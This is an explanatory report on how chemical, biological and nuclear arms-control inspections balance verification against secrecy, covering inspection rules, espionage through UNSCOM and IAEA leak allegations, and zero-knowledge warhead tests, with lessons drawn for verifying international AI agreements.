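Chemical companies made little or no money from chemical weapons and disliked being associated with them. During the 1980s Iraq used poison gas made partly with Western materials, which brought the suppliers bad publicity and new export controls. At a conference in Canberra in 1989, industry representatives endorsed a complete ban. Trade associations then advised the negotiators on which chemicals to list, which records plants already kept and how to protect trade secrets.

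Governments also tested the rules before signing a treaty. An early American trial took place in 1989 at a working Akzo plant in West Virginia. Britain used military sites to practice challenge inspections, in which one treaty party demands to inspect a site in another's territory. In 1984 the United States had proposed giving hosts no right to refuse such a demand, but by 1991 it favored managed access instead.

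The treaty also made it expensive to stay out. Since 2000 it has allowed its parties to trade certain weapons ingredients only with one another. American manufacturers estimated that they could lose about $600 million a year in exports if the United States did not join, and they lobbied the Senate to ratify it.

### A routine inspection

The treaty sorts chemicals into three lists, called schedules. Schedule 1 contains weapons such as sarin, which have few peaceful uses. Schedule 2 mostly contains ingredients that industry uses in modest amounts, and Schedule 3 covers chemicals that industry makes in bulk. A fourth category covers plants that make other organic chemicals and could perhaps switch to weapons. The OPCW's *Chemical Weapons Convention* sets different rules for each of these four categories.

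| | Schedule 2 plants | Schedule 3 plants | Other chemical plants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minimum notice | 48 hours | 120 hours | 120 hours |
| Longest visit without the host's consent to more | 96 hours | 24 hours | 24 hours |
| Access to records | As needed to check the declaration | If both sides agree | If both sides agree |
| Most visits to one site in a year | 2 | 2 | 2 |

A company that makes a Schedule 3 chemical first declares its output only as a range, such as 200 to 1,000 tonnes, so competitors learn little from the declaration. Software then picks Schedule 3 and other plants for inspection at random, weighted by geography and by what the OPCW knows about each plant. The host government sends escorts with the inspectors. India's National Authority for the Chemical Weapons Convention tells its escorts to protect the plant's confidential information and to clear up the inspectors'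 doubts.

Inspectors follow the materials from the feed store through the pipes to the reaction vessels, then on to storage and waste treatment. The treaty lists the outside of the vessels, but not the inside, among the things they may examine. They can take samples to check that no undeclared listed chemical is present, but at Schedule 3 and other plants they need the government's consent to send a sample to an outside laboratory. Control panels may reveal some process conditions, but inspectors can do most of this work without learning which catalyst the company uses or how much product it gets from each batch.

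The treaty also limits how many inspections a country receives each year. For Schedule 3 and other plants together, the maximum is three plus 5% of the declared sites, or 20 if that is lower. A country with 100 sites can receive eight inspections a year. The limit reaches 20 at 340 sites and stays there, so in a country with 1,000 sites a plant would be inspected on average once every 50 years.

The OPCW carried out 200 industry inspections in 39 countries in 2025, covering 11 Schedule 1 sites, 49 Schedule 2 sites, 10 Schedule 3 sites and 130 other plants (OPCW, 2026). It planned 210 for 2026 and 241 for 2027, but warned that travel costs and poor security might prevent it from finishing the 2026 program. Money has since become a bigger problem. *US arrears leave chemical weapons watchdog facing budget crisis* (Deutsch, 2026) reported that in November the organization was missing a quarter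 of its annual budget of €83 million, largely because the United States had not paid its dues.

### A challenge inspection

Routine inspections under the Chemical Weapons Convention take place at declared plants. The Center for Nonproliferation Studies explains that a challenge inspection can take place at any facility, declared or not. Gade (2013), a former chief inspector, considers challenge inspections the treaty's most significant provision. *Challenge Inspections Pursuant to Article IX*, on the US Chemical Weapons Convention Web Site, gives the full procedure.

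The accusing state describes its suspicion and draws a perimeter around the site, at least 10 meters outside any building. The host learns the location at least 12 hours before the inspectors land. It can propose a wider perimeter, but must bring the team to the site within 36 hours of landing. The two sides then have up to 72 hours to agree on a perimeter, after which the host's version stands. At an undeclared site, the host can therefore keep inspectors outside for as long as

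12 + 36 + 72 = 120 hours,

or five days after it learns the location. Declared sites have to open much sooner.

To stop the host from removing evidence during this time, the treaty requires it to start recording all departing vehicles within 12 hours of the team's landing. Once inspectors reach the perimeter, they watch the exits and can search trucks, subject to managed access. They cannot search people or private cars leaving the site. This limit is reasonable when the evidence is a chemical reactor, but an employee could carry a model's weights out in a pocket.

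Inside the perimeter, the inspectors and the host negotiate access to each place. The host can remove papers, cover equipment, log off computers and admit only one inspector to an especially sensitive area. It can also limit sample analysis to checking whether a listed chemical or its breakdown products are present. The OPCW's portable analyzers have a mode for this that hides every result except a match with the agreed list.

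Another option is to let inspectors choose a fixed number of rooms. Suppose that a building has 100 rooms, five of which contain evidence of a violation, and that inspectors may enter 20 of their choice. Their chance of finding at least one of the five is

1 − (80 × 79 × 78 × 77 × 76) ÷ (100 × 99 × 98 × 97 × 96) ≈ 68%,

and 80 rooms stay closed. With the evidence in a single room, the chance falls to 20%. Random selection therefore protects secrets well but catches small violations badly. The same would be true of racks in a data center.

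A host that covers an item must make every reasonable effort to show that the item has nothing to do with the accusation, for instance by lifting part of the cover or letting inspectors look in from a doorway. The host may protect national security and take account of its constitution, which gives national law some influence over access, but it may not use either to hide a violation. The inspectors leave after at most 84 hours unless the host agrees to more. Their report describes how much access they had, so a host that covers too much at least draws suspicion.

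### What inspectors may remember and repeat

The treaty's confidentiality annex is as binding as its main articles, according to the US Chemical Weapons Convention Web Site's *Article-by-Article Analysis of the Convention*. Inspectors may request only what they need and may not record unrelated things they happen to see. A plant can keep its sensitive plans and photographs locked up on site. The organization's staff see confidential material only if their work requires it, and the government concerned gets 30 days' notice before anyone receives clearance.

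Staff sign secrecy agreements that last until five years after they leave, and the annex also forbids them to disclose secrets after their employment ends. If a government alleges a breach, the director-general must investigate and can discipline the person or, in serious cases, waive their immunity from prosecution. But the organization accepts no liability for leaks by its staff, so a company could not expect compensation from it if an inspector leaked a valuable process. The annex sets no waiting period before an inspector may join a competitor of a company they inspected. An AI developer whose advantage lies in a few training methods would probably want both compensation for leaks and a waiting period.

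### Why nobody has demanded a challenge inspection

No challenge inspection has ever taken place. One explanation is deterrence. A government that knows inspectors could arrive within days may avoid cheating, or may answer a rival's questions privately before they become a formal accusation. This explanation is hard to test because nobody can count violations that never happened.

The treaty's history since 2013 suggests that political weakness explains more. Syria joined that year and, according to the OPCW's *Opening Statement by the Director-General to the 110th Session* (2025), obstructed and deceived inspectors for 12 years. Other governments suspected this but never demanded a challenge inspection, relying instead on special missions that needed Syrian cooperation. After the Assad government fell, inspectors visited four undeclared suspect locations in a single trip in August 2025.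 In February 2026 five European governments concluded that the Russian opposition leader Alexei Navalny had been poisoned with the toxin epibatidine, and they informed the OPCW by letter. The OPCW's staff cannot open an investigation themselves, as the director-general reminded governments when allegations arose in Sudan.

Requesting a challenge inspection is risky for the accusing state. Three-quarters of the OPCW's 41-member council can block a request they consider frivolous or abusive, a cheat with five days to clean up might look innocent, and the accused state could demand an inspection in return. The IAEA had the same problem with special inspections before the Additional Protocol. If an AI agreement reserved its most intrusive inspections for formal accusations, states might never use them.

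This record also limits what we can learn about secrecy from the chemical treaty. Inspectors have tested the routine rules in thousands of plants, but they have used the full challenge procedure only in exercises. The absence of leaks from real challenge inspections is therefore not evidence of how well shrouds and random selection of rooms would protect a hostile state's secrets.

### The biological protocol

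The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 bans germ weapons but created no inspectorate. The Soviet Union joined and then ran a huge secret weapons program. From 1995 the parties negotiated a protocol to add checks, and in 2001 the Hungarian chairman, Tibor Tóth, presented a complete draft. It would have required governments to declare their biodefense programs, their highest-security laboratories and some production plants. Small teams would have visited randomly selected declared sites for about two days, after two weeks' notice, and the host would have decided how much they saw. A separate procedure covered investigations of suspected violations.

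The Pharmaceutical Research and Manufacturers of America, the drug companies' trade association, opposed the random visits but was more open to investigations of specific accusations. A drug company may spend years breeding the microbe that makes its product. An inspector who carried away a few cells on a swab could grow more, and would then have part of the company's production process. Companies also feared that customers who heard of a visit by weapons inspectors would assume the company was involved in weapons work.

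In July 2001 the American negotiator, Donald Mahley, rejected the draft protocol and said that changes to the text could not save it. He argued that it would put national security and business secrets at risk while doing little to catch or deter cheats. In the terms of Coe and Vaynman's model, he was saying that detecting cheating would require more monitoring than a state could safely accept.

A biological weapons maker can start from a tiny culture, grow a stock quickly and sterilize the equipment afterward. The yes-or-no test that works for sarin is much less informative for anthrax, because a vaccine laboratory may have a good reason to keep it. The United States held few trial visits of its own, and its officials concluded that a short visit could expose a valuable process without establishing what the plant was for.

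The protocol's defenders could point to better experiences. Britain, Australia and other countries had run trial visits to biological plants and found that managed access could protect commercial secrets. Chemical inspectors could already enter some drug factories, because large producers of synthetic organic chemicals fall under the chemical treaty. Defenders added that the visits were meant to make it harder to hide a weapons program inside a declared plant, and that nobody expected them to prove innocence. They also complained that American negotiators had helped to weaken the visits and then rejected them as ineffective.

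Iraq's case gave each side some support. UN inspectors had far broader rights there after 1991 than the protocol offered, yet Iraq did not admit to an offensive biological program until 1995. Records helped expose the program by showing that Iraq had imported far more bacterial growth medium than its hospitals could use. Comparing records helped reveal what inspecting fermenters had not, which is encouraging for checks on chips and electricity.

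Concern for industry's secrets was probably not decisive by itself. In September 2001 *The New York Times* revealed secret American biodefense projects, including work on a copy of a Soviet germ bomb. These projects gave the US government its own reasons to avoid declarations and visits.

The treaty's parties set up a working group in 2022 to discuss compliance and verification, among other subjects. In September 2025 President Trump promised an American-led effort to enforce the treaty with an AI verification system. Talks continue, but in late 2026 the treaty still had no inspectorate and no agreed system of verification.

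### Which conditions hold for AI companies

Chemical companies accepted checks on weapons that they did not want to sell. That was the most important condition for chemical inspections, and it is largely missing for AI. A ban on models built to design weapons might win similar support, but a cap on training compute would restrict AI companies' main product, so they would lose money even if inspectors never leaked anything.

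Chemical inspectors can also separate evidence of a violation from trade secrets reasonably well, since a test for sarin need not reveal a catalyst. Whether AI inspectors could do the same depends on the rule they are enforcing. They can check a compute total without reading the training code, but enforcing a ban on certain research methods would require them to look at the ideas a company wants to protect. Such a ban would put AI developers closer to the position of the drug companies.

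AI verification would also be much more burdensome. Chemical inspections are spread over thousands of plants, but frontier training happens in relatively few data centers. Under the chemical treaty's formula, a country with 20 such data centers would receive at most four visits a year. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes far more intrusive verification. Inspectors would initially have continuous physical access to chips, and nobody could keep more than the equivalent of 16 H100 chips outside monitored sites. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that verification could leak sensitive information, but consider the danger of superintelligence greater.

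Governments could more easily reproduce the trade incentive. AI developers depend on a few chip suppliers, so an agreement that reserved advanced chips for its members would hurt countries that stayed out, at least those that cannot make their own. It would put less pressure on the United States and China than on any other country.

Trial inspections don't need a treaty. The OPCW still holds practice sessions. Indian Chemical News' *OPCW and Malaysia lead hands-on training to boost chemical weapons inspection readiness* describes a three-day course in Kuala Lumpur in 2026 where regulators and companies worked through inspection procedures. An AI company could invite a mock team into one data center, give it a made-up rule to check, and then ask it to write down everything else it had learned.

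## Recorded cases of espionage and leaks through inspections

A practice inspection shows what honest inspectors learn by accident, but not what an intelligence service would take if it had people on the team. The best-documented evidence on infiltration of this kind comes from the UN Special Commission (UNSCOM), which the Security Council created in 1991 to find and destroy Iraq's chemical and biological weapons and its longer-range missiles.

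### The UN Special Commission in Iraq

UNSCOM had few instruments of its own, and governments lent it most of its staff and paid their salaries. Inspectors also depended on intelligence leads, such as a defector's tip or a satellite photograph, according to the Washington Post's *Nuclear Needles in an Iraqi Haystack* (1992).

As Iraq went on hiding weapons, the inspectors began to eavesdrop. Scott Ritter, a former US Marine officer on UNSCOM's staff, asked Israeli intelligence for commercial radio scanners and recorders. Rolf Ekeus, the Swedish diplomat who then led UNSCOM, approved their use in 1996, and inspectors carried them around Iraq in backpacks, Time reported. *U.S. Says It Collected Iraq Intelligence Via UNSCOM* (Lippman and Gellman, 1999) reports that inspectors took the recordings by hand to Britain, Israel and the United States, where analysts decoded them. Some contained warnings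 that inspectors were on their way and orders to hide banned material. The decoding took too long for UNSCOM to catch anyone in the act, but it did learn how the concealment worked.

The security units that hid the weapons also protected Saddam Hussein, and they used the same encrypted frequencies for both jobs. Inspectors could not record communications about the weapons without also recording those about his security. Ekeus said he had warned members of the Security Council about this in early 1997.

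In March 1998 the United States took over the operation and installed automatic monitors that sent the intercepts by satellite to the National Security Agency (NSA), its eavesdropping service. Washington allowed only Richard Butler, who had succeeded Ekeus, and Butler's American deputy to see the results. The NSA supplied only partial transcripts, where Israel had supplied complete ones. The United States kept the rest, including material that might help it destabilize the Iraqi government. American officials said they passed on everything relevant to banned weapons, but UNSCOM could not check this. Some of its staff grew so suspicious that the Americans arranged a visit to NSA headquarters to show them the raw material.

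The reason for the takeover is disputed. American officials said UNSCOM's leaders feared for inspectors' lives if they were caught with scanners. Ritter said Washington had pushed Britain and Israel out to get sole control.

A separate operation seems to have been unrelated to UNSCOM's work. In 1996 American technicians installed equipment to send pictures from UNSCOM's cameras at Iraqi sites to its Baghdad office. The Washington Post reported in March 1999 that they had also hidden antennas in the equipment to intercept microwave messages between Iraqi commanders and their troops. Springer's *UN Panel on Iraq Recommends 'Reinforced' Monitoring Regime* points out that, unlike with the radio scanning, UNSCOM did not know about this operation and the messages did not concern banned weapons. According to CBS News' *Did US Inspectors Spy On Iraq?*, the Post also said that at least two other technicians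 on the camera system worked for the CIA.

The evidence for these operations is uneven. US officials admitted the radio intercepts in January 1999, though they called any extra intelligence a bonus. The hidden antennas remain an allegation by unnamed officials. A White House spokesman agreed that the United States had gathered intelligence but would not say whether UNSCOM knew. Ekeus, Butler and UN Secretary-General Kofi Annan denied knowing of the operation. Ritter also claimed that a team including nine CIA officials was in Iraq during a coup attempt in June 1996 and might have organized it. CBS News noted that Ritter did not offer proof for all of his claims.

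### How the story came out and what followed

Ritter resigned in August 1998 and accused the United States of cutting off intelligence to UNSCOM. The Washington Post had much of the story by that autumn but agreed not to publish the methods after officials said that doing so would harm national security. On January 6, 1999, the Post and the Boston Globe reported, citing sources in Annan's office, that UNSCOM had helped the United States spy on Saddam's security services. Butler replied, "We have never conducted spying for anybody." *'Spying' by UNSCOM Denied* (Lippman and Goshko, 1999) cites sources who said Annan's team wanted to be rid of Butler, so a quarrel inside the UN may be part of the reason the case became public.

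Iraq had already stopped the inspections in August 1998, before the reports appeared. UNSCOM's remaining staff left in December, just before the United States and Britain bombed Iraq. According to press reports summarized in Arms Control Today's *UN Creates New Panel to Review Iraqi Disarmament*, intelligence gained through UNSCOM helped the Americans choose targets. Coe and Vaynman's model assumes this kind of harm.

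The revelations made it harder for UNSCOM to return. Russia called for its abolition, although the Acronym Institute quotes the Russian ambassador as saying that Moscow had lost confidence in Butler over a report on Iraq in December 1998. Butler announced in February 1999 that he would not seek another term. In December 1999 the Security Council replaced UNSCOM with the UN Monitoring, Verification and Inspection Commission (UNMOVIC). By the following April about two-thirds of UNSCOM's professional staff had left.

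UNSCOM could not decode its own recordings, so the government that decoded them decided what UNSCOM saw. An AI inspectorate could give one member state the same power, without anyone planning it, if it sent data center records to that state's experts for analysis.

### What Saddam Hussein was protecting

Koblentz, a political scientist whose research Coe and Vaynman draw on, found that Saddam obstructed inspectors in the late 1990s largely to protect his regime. The United States was then helping Saddam's domestic opponents, and the CIA had reportedly used inspection visits to coordinate with coup plotters. The presidential palaces were large enough to hide weapons work, so inspectors had good reason to enter them, but a visit would also show how the guards protected Saddam. The Special Security Office was responsible for both concealing weapons programs and keeping Saddam alive.

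Almost all the visits that Iraq obstructed involved sites like these. Obstruction at the Special Security Office is weak evidence that Iraq was protecting the regime rather than weapons, because a government hiding weapons would also have kept inspectors out. Captured recordings of Saddam's meetings are stronger evidence, because they include senior officials discussing whether giving in to the inspectors' latest request would endanger the regime. Iraq had also suspended its weapons programs by 1996, so it had less to hide in the years of the worst confrontations.

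Other researchers have argued that Saddam wanted Iran and domestic enemies to believe that Iraq still had the weapons. He could have had both motives. Koblentz's explanation is less convincing for the early 1990s, when Iraq was concealing a biological program. Senior American officials took the later refusals as a sign of hidden weapons, even though some of their analysts suggested that Iraq might be refusing partly out of fear for the regime.

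### The rules for UNSCOM's successor

In March 1999, a panel under the Brazilian ambassador Celso Amorim recommended that the UN employ more of the inspectors directly and buy monitoring technology independently (Amorim, 1999, *Letter dated 27 March 1999, from the Chairman of the panels established*). It said governments could give the inspectors intelligence but should get none back. It also wanted inspections to be, if anything, more intrusive than UNSCOM's.

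UNMOVIC adopted most of this. Under its organizational plan, published by the United Nations (2000), most staff would be UN employees, whom the UN Charter forbids from taking instructions from any government. Only the chairman and one office could receive intelligence, and staff would see sensitive information only if they needed it. RFE/RL reported that UNMOVIC's chairman, Hans Blix, said the commission would immediately fire anyone who followed a government's orders.

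The one-way rule could lead intelligence services to share less, since they had been generous to UNSCOM partly because they got something in return. Amorim's panel hoped that better security would encourage governments to share more.

UNMOVIC's inspectors worked in Iraq for less than four months, from November 2002 until just before the American invasion in March 2003. In January, Saddam accused them of "purely intelligence work", such as collecting the names of scientists and asking about permitted weapons. CBS News' *Saddam Sees Spies In Disguise* reported that Saddam gave no specific evidence, and the UN and the IAEA rejected the charge. No public evidence has since shown that UNMOVIC's staff spied for a government, which is mildly encouraging, although the inspections were brief.

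The reforms also dealt mainly with disloyal staff, but a government can eavesdrop on loyal ones. In 2004 Blix said he suspected that the United States had bugged his home and office before the war, but admitted he had no hard evidence, according to Dawn's *Blix says he suspects US spied on him* (2004). Butler told reporters he was "well aware" of similar monitoring, The Independent reported. That December, JURIST's *US bugged UN nuclear chief’s phones in ouster bid* (2004) relayed a report that the Americans had tapped the phones of Mohamed ElBaradei, then head of the IAEA, while looking for a way to remove him. After a former British minister claimed that Britain had spied on Annan, the UN said it would step up precautions against bugging at its New York headquarters (Whitaker and Buncombe, *UN steps up anti-spying measures as Blix reveals belief he was bugged*, 2004).

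### Iran's accusations against the IAEA

Some of the leaks Iran complains about did happen. The IAEA sends confidential reports on Iran to its member governments, and journalists often obtain them. Asharq Al-Awsat's *Iran Vows Legal Action over IAEA Confidential Report Leak* describes a protest by Iran's ambassador after Reuters used one of these reports to reveal plans for more advanced centrifuges at Natanz. The ambassador objected to how much detail the reports contain and how the agency distributes them. Nobody has shown who leaked that report, and any government that received it could have done so.

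Iran's most serious charge is that the IAEA gave Israel the locations of Iranian nuclear research sites and the names of scientists. According to Fair Observer, Iran claimed in 2025 to have documents showing that Rafael Grossi, the agency's head, had passed this information to Israeli intelligence. *Iran Slams IAEA For Role In Nuke Scientists' Deaths* (Singh, 2025) reports that in July, a month after Israel's attack, an Iranian consul general said IAEA staff had leaked the addresses of 16 scientists and researchers whom Israel killed.

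The documents that Iran published on June 12, 2025, the day before the attack, fall well short of this. Shafaq News' *IAEA director-Israel collaboration* (2025) says they included a request from Israel's envoy for an urgent meeting with Grossi in May 2016. Grossi was then an Argentine ambassador and did not take over the agency until December 2019. Ynetnews' *Iran publishes ‘sensitive’ Israeli documents, alleges IAEA-Israel collusion* says another document appears to be a plan for a university panel discussion. Israel Hayom's *Iranian media claims first leak from documents allegedly stolen from Israel* (2025) found no concrete evidence in the documents. Ynetnews and Israel Hayom are Israeli outlets with an interest in dismissing the charge, but anyone can compare their descriptions with what Iran published.

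Later in 2025 Iran's intelligence minister made a different claim, that Israel had spied on the IAEA and collected photographs of Grossi's family (Channel 8's *Tehran Publishes Leaked Data, Claims Israel Monitored UN Nuclear Watchdog*). That would make the agency a victim of Israeli intelligence rather than its accomplice. This claim is easier to believe, given what UN inspectors have said about their own phones, but nobody has independently verified it.

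In a confidential report of May 31, 2025, the IAEA said it had "conclusive evidence" that Iran had collected and studied highly sensitive agency documents several years earlier, according to Shafaq News' *IAEA director accuses Iran of breaching trust* (2025). The agency has not published that evidence. An inspected party with such documents could learn what inspectors already know and work out what it still has to hide.

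Iran repeated its charges in 2026. IRNA's *Iran warns IAEA confidentiality breaches enabled nuclear sabotage* (2026) reported that in September Iran said breaches of confidentiality had helped saboteurs attack its nuclear plants. In November its atomic energy chief, Mohammad Eslami, said that Grossi had effectively become an enemy who passed information to Iran's other enemies. The agency did not immediately respond, according to Prensa Latina's *Iran accuses IAEA of sharing information with its adversaries* (2026). Press accounts of these statements mention no new proof.

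The charge that the IAEA helped Israel find scientists therefore remains unproved. Inspectors meet plant staff and learn their names, but they would have little reason to know where the staff live, and Israel has other ways of finding out. Iran has reason for fear even if the charge is false, because the United States and Israel are both members of the IAEA, and the United States sits on the board that receives its reports. An inspector who follows every rule may still reveal to Iran's attackers how much uranium Iran has and where it is.

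In a November 2025 report, the IAEA offered to discuss new inspection arrangements that would take account of Iran's security concerns, provided they stayed within the existing safeguards agreement. Iran has not let inspectors back into the bombed sites, so nobody has tested any such arrangement.

### Attacks on files

In April 2018 Dutch officials caught four Russian military intelligence officers beside the OPCW's headquarters in The Hague, with a car full of equipment for breaking into its Wi-Fi network. The organization was then working on the case of Sergei Skripal, a former Russian spy poisoned in England. The Dutch government expelled the four officers and, in October, published its evidence. Russia denied the attempt and called the trip routine. The OPCW has since raised extra money from its members for cybersecurity, but the public record does not show whether its defenses would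 now stop such an attack.

In a 2015 bank supervision case, a former examiner at the Federal Reserve Bank of New York who had moved to Goldman Sachs pleaded guilty to obtaining confidential supervisory documents. A former colleague who had supplied them while still working at the New York Fed also pleaded guilty. Goldman Sachs had reported the leak itself, and regulators later fined it. A rival state that benefited from a leak would be much less likely to report it, and a court could not easily make it hand over the evidence.

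### Why nobody can calculate how often inspectors spy

| Case | Standing of the evidence | Safeguard adopted or offered | Test of the safeguard |
|---|---|---|---|
| UNSCOM radio intercepts | Admitted; US denies misusing UNSCOM | UN employees, one-way intelligence | Under four months in Iraq |
| Antennas in UNSCOM's cameras | Alleged; US declined to comment on details | Independent purchase of equipment | Under four months in Iraq |
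| Bugging of inspection chiefs | Alleged | More precautions at UN headquarters | No public result |
| IAEA passing names to Israel | Alleged, without public proof | Talks on new arrangements | None, as Iran has not agreed |
| Iran taking IAEA documents | Alleged; IAEA has not published its evidence | None announced | None |
| Attempt to hack the OPCW | Dutch evidence published; Russia denies it | More money for cybersecurity | No public result |
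| New York Fed documents | Proved by guilty pleas | Fines and prosecutions | No public result |

Dividing these cases by the number of inspections would understate the risk, because successful spies stay hidden and the list contains mainly operations that failed or that somebody exposed. The true number is twice the known one if half of all such operations become public, and 20 times the known one if only one in 20 does, and nobody knows which figure is closer. The UNSCOM case might have stayed secret if Ritter had not resigned and UN officials had not talked to reporters.

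Accusations are also a poor measure, because a state that wants inspectors out has a reason to invent them. For years Iraq accused UNSCOM of spying, and it turned out to be at least partly right. It later accused UNMOVIC of much the same thing, but nobody has confirmed that accusation. Even an admitted case can be forgotten. The media watchdog FAIR found that by 2002 the press was describing the spying through UNSCOM as merely an Iraqi allegation.

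The cases show where inspectorates are vulnerable. UNSCOM relied on borrowed staff, borrowed equipment and analysis that others controlled. An AI inspectorate could avoid all three weaknesses before its first visit, but doing so would be expensive. It would probably have to borrow staff, at least at first, because most people who understand frontier AI systems work for the companies or governments it would inspect.

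## Tests of confirming a warhead without seeing its design

Since the 1990s, physicists have been trying to build devices that examine a nuclear warhead and show the inspector only whether it is genuine, so that the inspector learns no design secrets that could be leaked.

US-Russian treaties have mostly counted missiles, submarines and bombers, which are large and hard to fake. A treaty that limited the warheads themselves, including those in storage, would need a way to tell a warhead from a dummy. Otherwise a state could dismantle dummies and keep the real ones at a secret site, as *Reconstructions of Single Pixel X-Ray Transforms with Applications in Nuclear-Disarmament Verification* (2026) points out.

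Plutonium and highly enriched uranium give off gamma rays and neutrons that a detector can pick up from a few meters away. But the same radiation can reveal how much material the warhead contains, which isotopes (forms of an element with different masses) are in it, and how its parts fit together. The state that owns the warhead, called the host, treats all of this as a military secret. It also has a legal reason for secrecy, because the Non-Proliferation Treaty forbids nuclear powers from helping other countries build nuclear weapons.

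### Attributes and templates

An information barrier is a device that measures something secret and shows only an agreed result, such as a green or red light. Designers have taken two approaches to deciding what the lights should mean.

In the attribute approach, the two sides agree on properties that a genuine item must have, such as a minimum mass of plutonium. Mayhew and colleagues explain that the allowed range is hard to set because a narrow range reveals the true value and a wide one lets fakes pass. Glaser, Barak and Goldston point out in *A New Approach to Nuclear Warhead Verification Using a Zero-Knowledge Protocol* that a host who knows the criteria also knows exactly which kinds of cheating will go undetected. If the minimum is 2 kilograms and a component contains 4, the host can remove 1.9 kilograms and the component will still pass.

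In the template approach, the device compares each item with a reference that both sides accept as genuine. This can catch much smaller changes. In a computer simulation by Glaser and colleagues, the removal of 800 grams of plutonium showed up clearly. But someone must first establish that the reference is real. The usual proposal is to take it from a randomly chosen weapon in service, presumably because a state would not arm its missiles with dummies.

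### The Trilateral Initiative

In 1996 the United States, Russia and the IAEA began the Trilateral Initiative to work out how the agency could monitor surplus material from weapons programs without learning about weapon design. *Verification Is Possible* (Mayhew 2021) reports that the experts quickly concluded that existing measurement methods would reveal too much if inspectors saw the raw data. They chose the attribute approach, with three yes-or-no questions: is plutonium present, is it weapons-grade, and is there more than an agreed minimum? *The Trilateral Initiative* (2014) records 98 joint events in six years, but the governments ended the project in 2002, before anyone had a working device.

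Scientists continued the work without the IAEA. *AVNG* (Smith and MacArthur, 2019) reports that a Russian weapons laboratory in Sarov built the device with American funding and demonstrated it to American observers over three days in June 2009. The device filled a shielded room and used a neutron counter to measure mass and a gamma-ray detector to identify isotopes. Plutonium counted as weapons-grade if it contained less than one-tenth as much plutonium-240 as plutonium-239, and the minimum mass was 2 kilograms. *AVNG System Demonstration* (Kondratov, Livke and colleagues) reports that the lights gave the correct result for every test object.

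| Test object | Plutonium? | Weapons-grade? | Over 2 kg? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.5 kg of plutonium, isotope ratio 0.07 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| 1 kg of plutonium, isotope ratio 0.07 | Yes | Yes | No |
| 1 kg of plutonium, isotope ratio 0.25 | Yes | No | No |
| Imitation made of other radioactive materials | No | Not applicable | Not applicable |

The device also shut itself down when the testers opened a door during a secret measurement or cut the power. But the plutonium samples were unclassified and made for the demonstration, and nobody there was trying to extract a secret. So the trial showed that the device measured correctly, but not that it would withstand a determined intelligence service.

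### The UK-Norway exercises

Britain and Norway tested whether a country without nuclear weapons could help verify the dismantling of a warhead. They swapped roles to avoid exposing real secrets, so Norway played the nuclear power and British inspectors visited a mock dismantling plant there in June 2009. The UK government (2010) called the visit the first field test of the two countries' information barrier. According to Hoibraten (2011), each country had built a prototype from a jointly agreed design, using cheap commercial parts. A gamma-ray detector was connected to a control unit, which showed green if the agreed material was detected and red if it was not.

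That material was cobalt-60, which the UK government's *Presentation on the UK-Norway Initiative on nuclear warhead dismantlement verification* describes as a way to face the technical problems without the proliferation risk. The barrier therefore had no weapon secret to leak, and the exercise mainly tested procedures and cooperation. *Investigating the method of UK* (Reistad, Syed and colleagues, 2019) describes a later version of the barrier that checks for plutonium-239 and measures its ratio to plutonium-240.

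The United States and Britain, which both have warheads to protect, held their own exercise in 2010 and 2011. According to Hauck and Russell's *Review of the U.S.-U.K. Warhead Monitored Dismantlement Exercise* (2016), the teams played two fictional countries and negotiated the equipment and rules before one monitored the dismantling of the other's warhead. FAS's *Human Factors in Verifying Warhead Dismantlement* concludes that the participants' confidence in the process was easily disrupted. Rivals would presumably be quicker than these close allies to suspect a trick.

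### Comparing two warheads without taking a picture

An information barrier still holds the secret, and someone might extract it. Glaser and colleagues proposed a way to avoid recording the secret by applying the idea of a zero-knowledge proof to a physical object.

A generator fires neutrons through the warhead at a row of detectors. Each detector is a tube of gel containing tiny liquid droplets, and a neutron that hits a droplet can turn it into a visible bubble that stays in place. Thick or dense parts of the warhead block more neutrons, so the bubble counts would normally form a picture of its interior. To prevent this, the host first preloads each detector with the complement of the bubble count expected from a genuine warhead.

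Let M be the total that both sides want every detector to reach. If the reference warhead would add R bubbles to a particular detector, the host preloads M − R. An inspected item that adds X bubbles brings the total to

(M − R) + X.

If the item matches the reference, X equals R and the total is M in every detector. In the invented example below, M is 1,200 and a false warhead has too little metal in front of detector B.

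| Detector | Preload | True warhead adds | Total | False warhead adds | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 800 | 400 | 1,200 | 400 | 1,200 |
| B | 500 | 700 | 1,200 | 950 | 1,450 |
| C | 200 | 1,000 | 1,200 | 1,000 | 1,200 |

The inspector sees only the number both sides agreed on beforehand when the warhead is real, but the false one produces an excess at B, which reveals something about how it differs from the real design. A host therefore risks exposing its own secrets if it cheats or if it prepares the wrong preload by mistake.

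Real counts also vary at random, and the size of that variation must not reveal the design either. A count that averages 1,200 typically varies by about √1,200, or 35. The host makes the preload with neutrons too, so it varies in the same random way as the warhead's contribution, and together they vary by about 35 in every detector, whatever the design. If the host could instead put exactly 800 bubbles in detector A and 200 in C, only the warhead's contribution would vary, by about √400 = 20 in A and √1,000 ≈ 32 in C. An inspector who repeated the test often enough could work out R from that difference.

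Philippe, Goldston and colleagues tested the method at Princeton with seven detectors (*A physical zero-knowledge object-comparison system for nuclear warhead verification*, 2016). Steel and aluminum cubes under a hood stood in for the warhead. The team tested one matching arrangement of cubes and four false ones, ten times each, with a target of 1,191 bubbles per detector over the ten runs. The table gives the probability that a genuine item would, by chance, produce a mismatch at least as large as the one measured.

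| Item | Probability |
|---|---|
| Identical to the reference | 47% |
| Cubes swapped from left to right | Less than 1 in 10^15 |
| One steel cube added or removed (two tests) | Less than 1 in 10^15 |
| One steel cube replaced by aluminum | 1.3% |

The last case shows why the two sides would have to negotiate the pass mark. This fake would pass if inspectors rejected only items with a probability below 1%. A 5% threshold would catch it but also fail one genuine item in 20. Longer or repeated measurements would better separate fake items from genuine ones. The experiment's variation was also somewhat larger than in the ideal method, and part of the excess depended on the reference item. Philippe and colleagues note that the host would have to reduce this part to avoid leaking information over many inspections.

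A host could also try to cheat by making a false preload to match a false warhead. The inspector's defense is to decide at random which set of preloaded detectors goes with which item, including the reference. Suppose that there are n items in all and that a fake paired with the wrong preload still passes with probability β. The host's best chance of evading detection in one round is then

1/n + β(1 − 1/n).

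With ten items and β at 0.1, a cheat's chance of success is 0.19. With only one reference and one other item, a cheat succeeds about half the time even if the measurement is perfect, but the chance of succeeding in all five of five rounds is 1 in 32. Glaser and Goldston (2015) accordingly give the inspector's confidence as 50% after one round and 95% after five.

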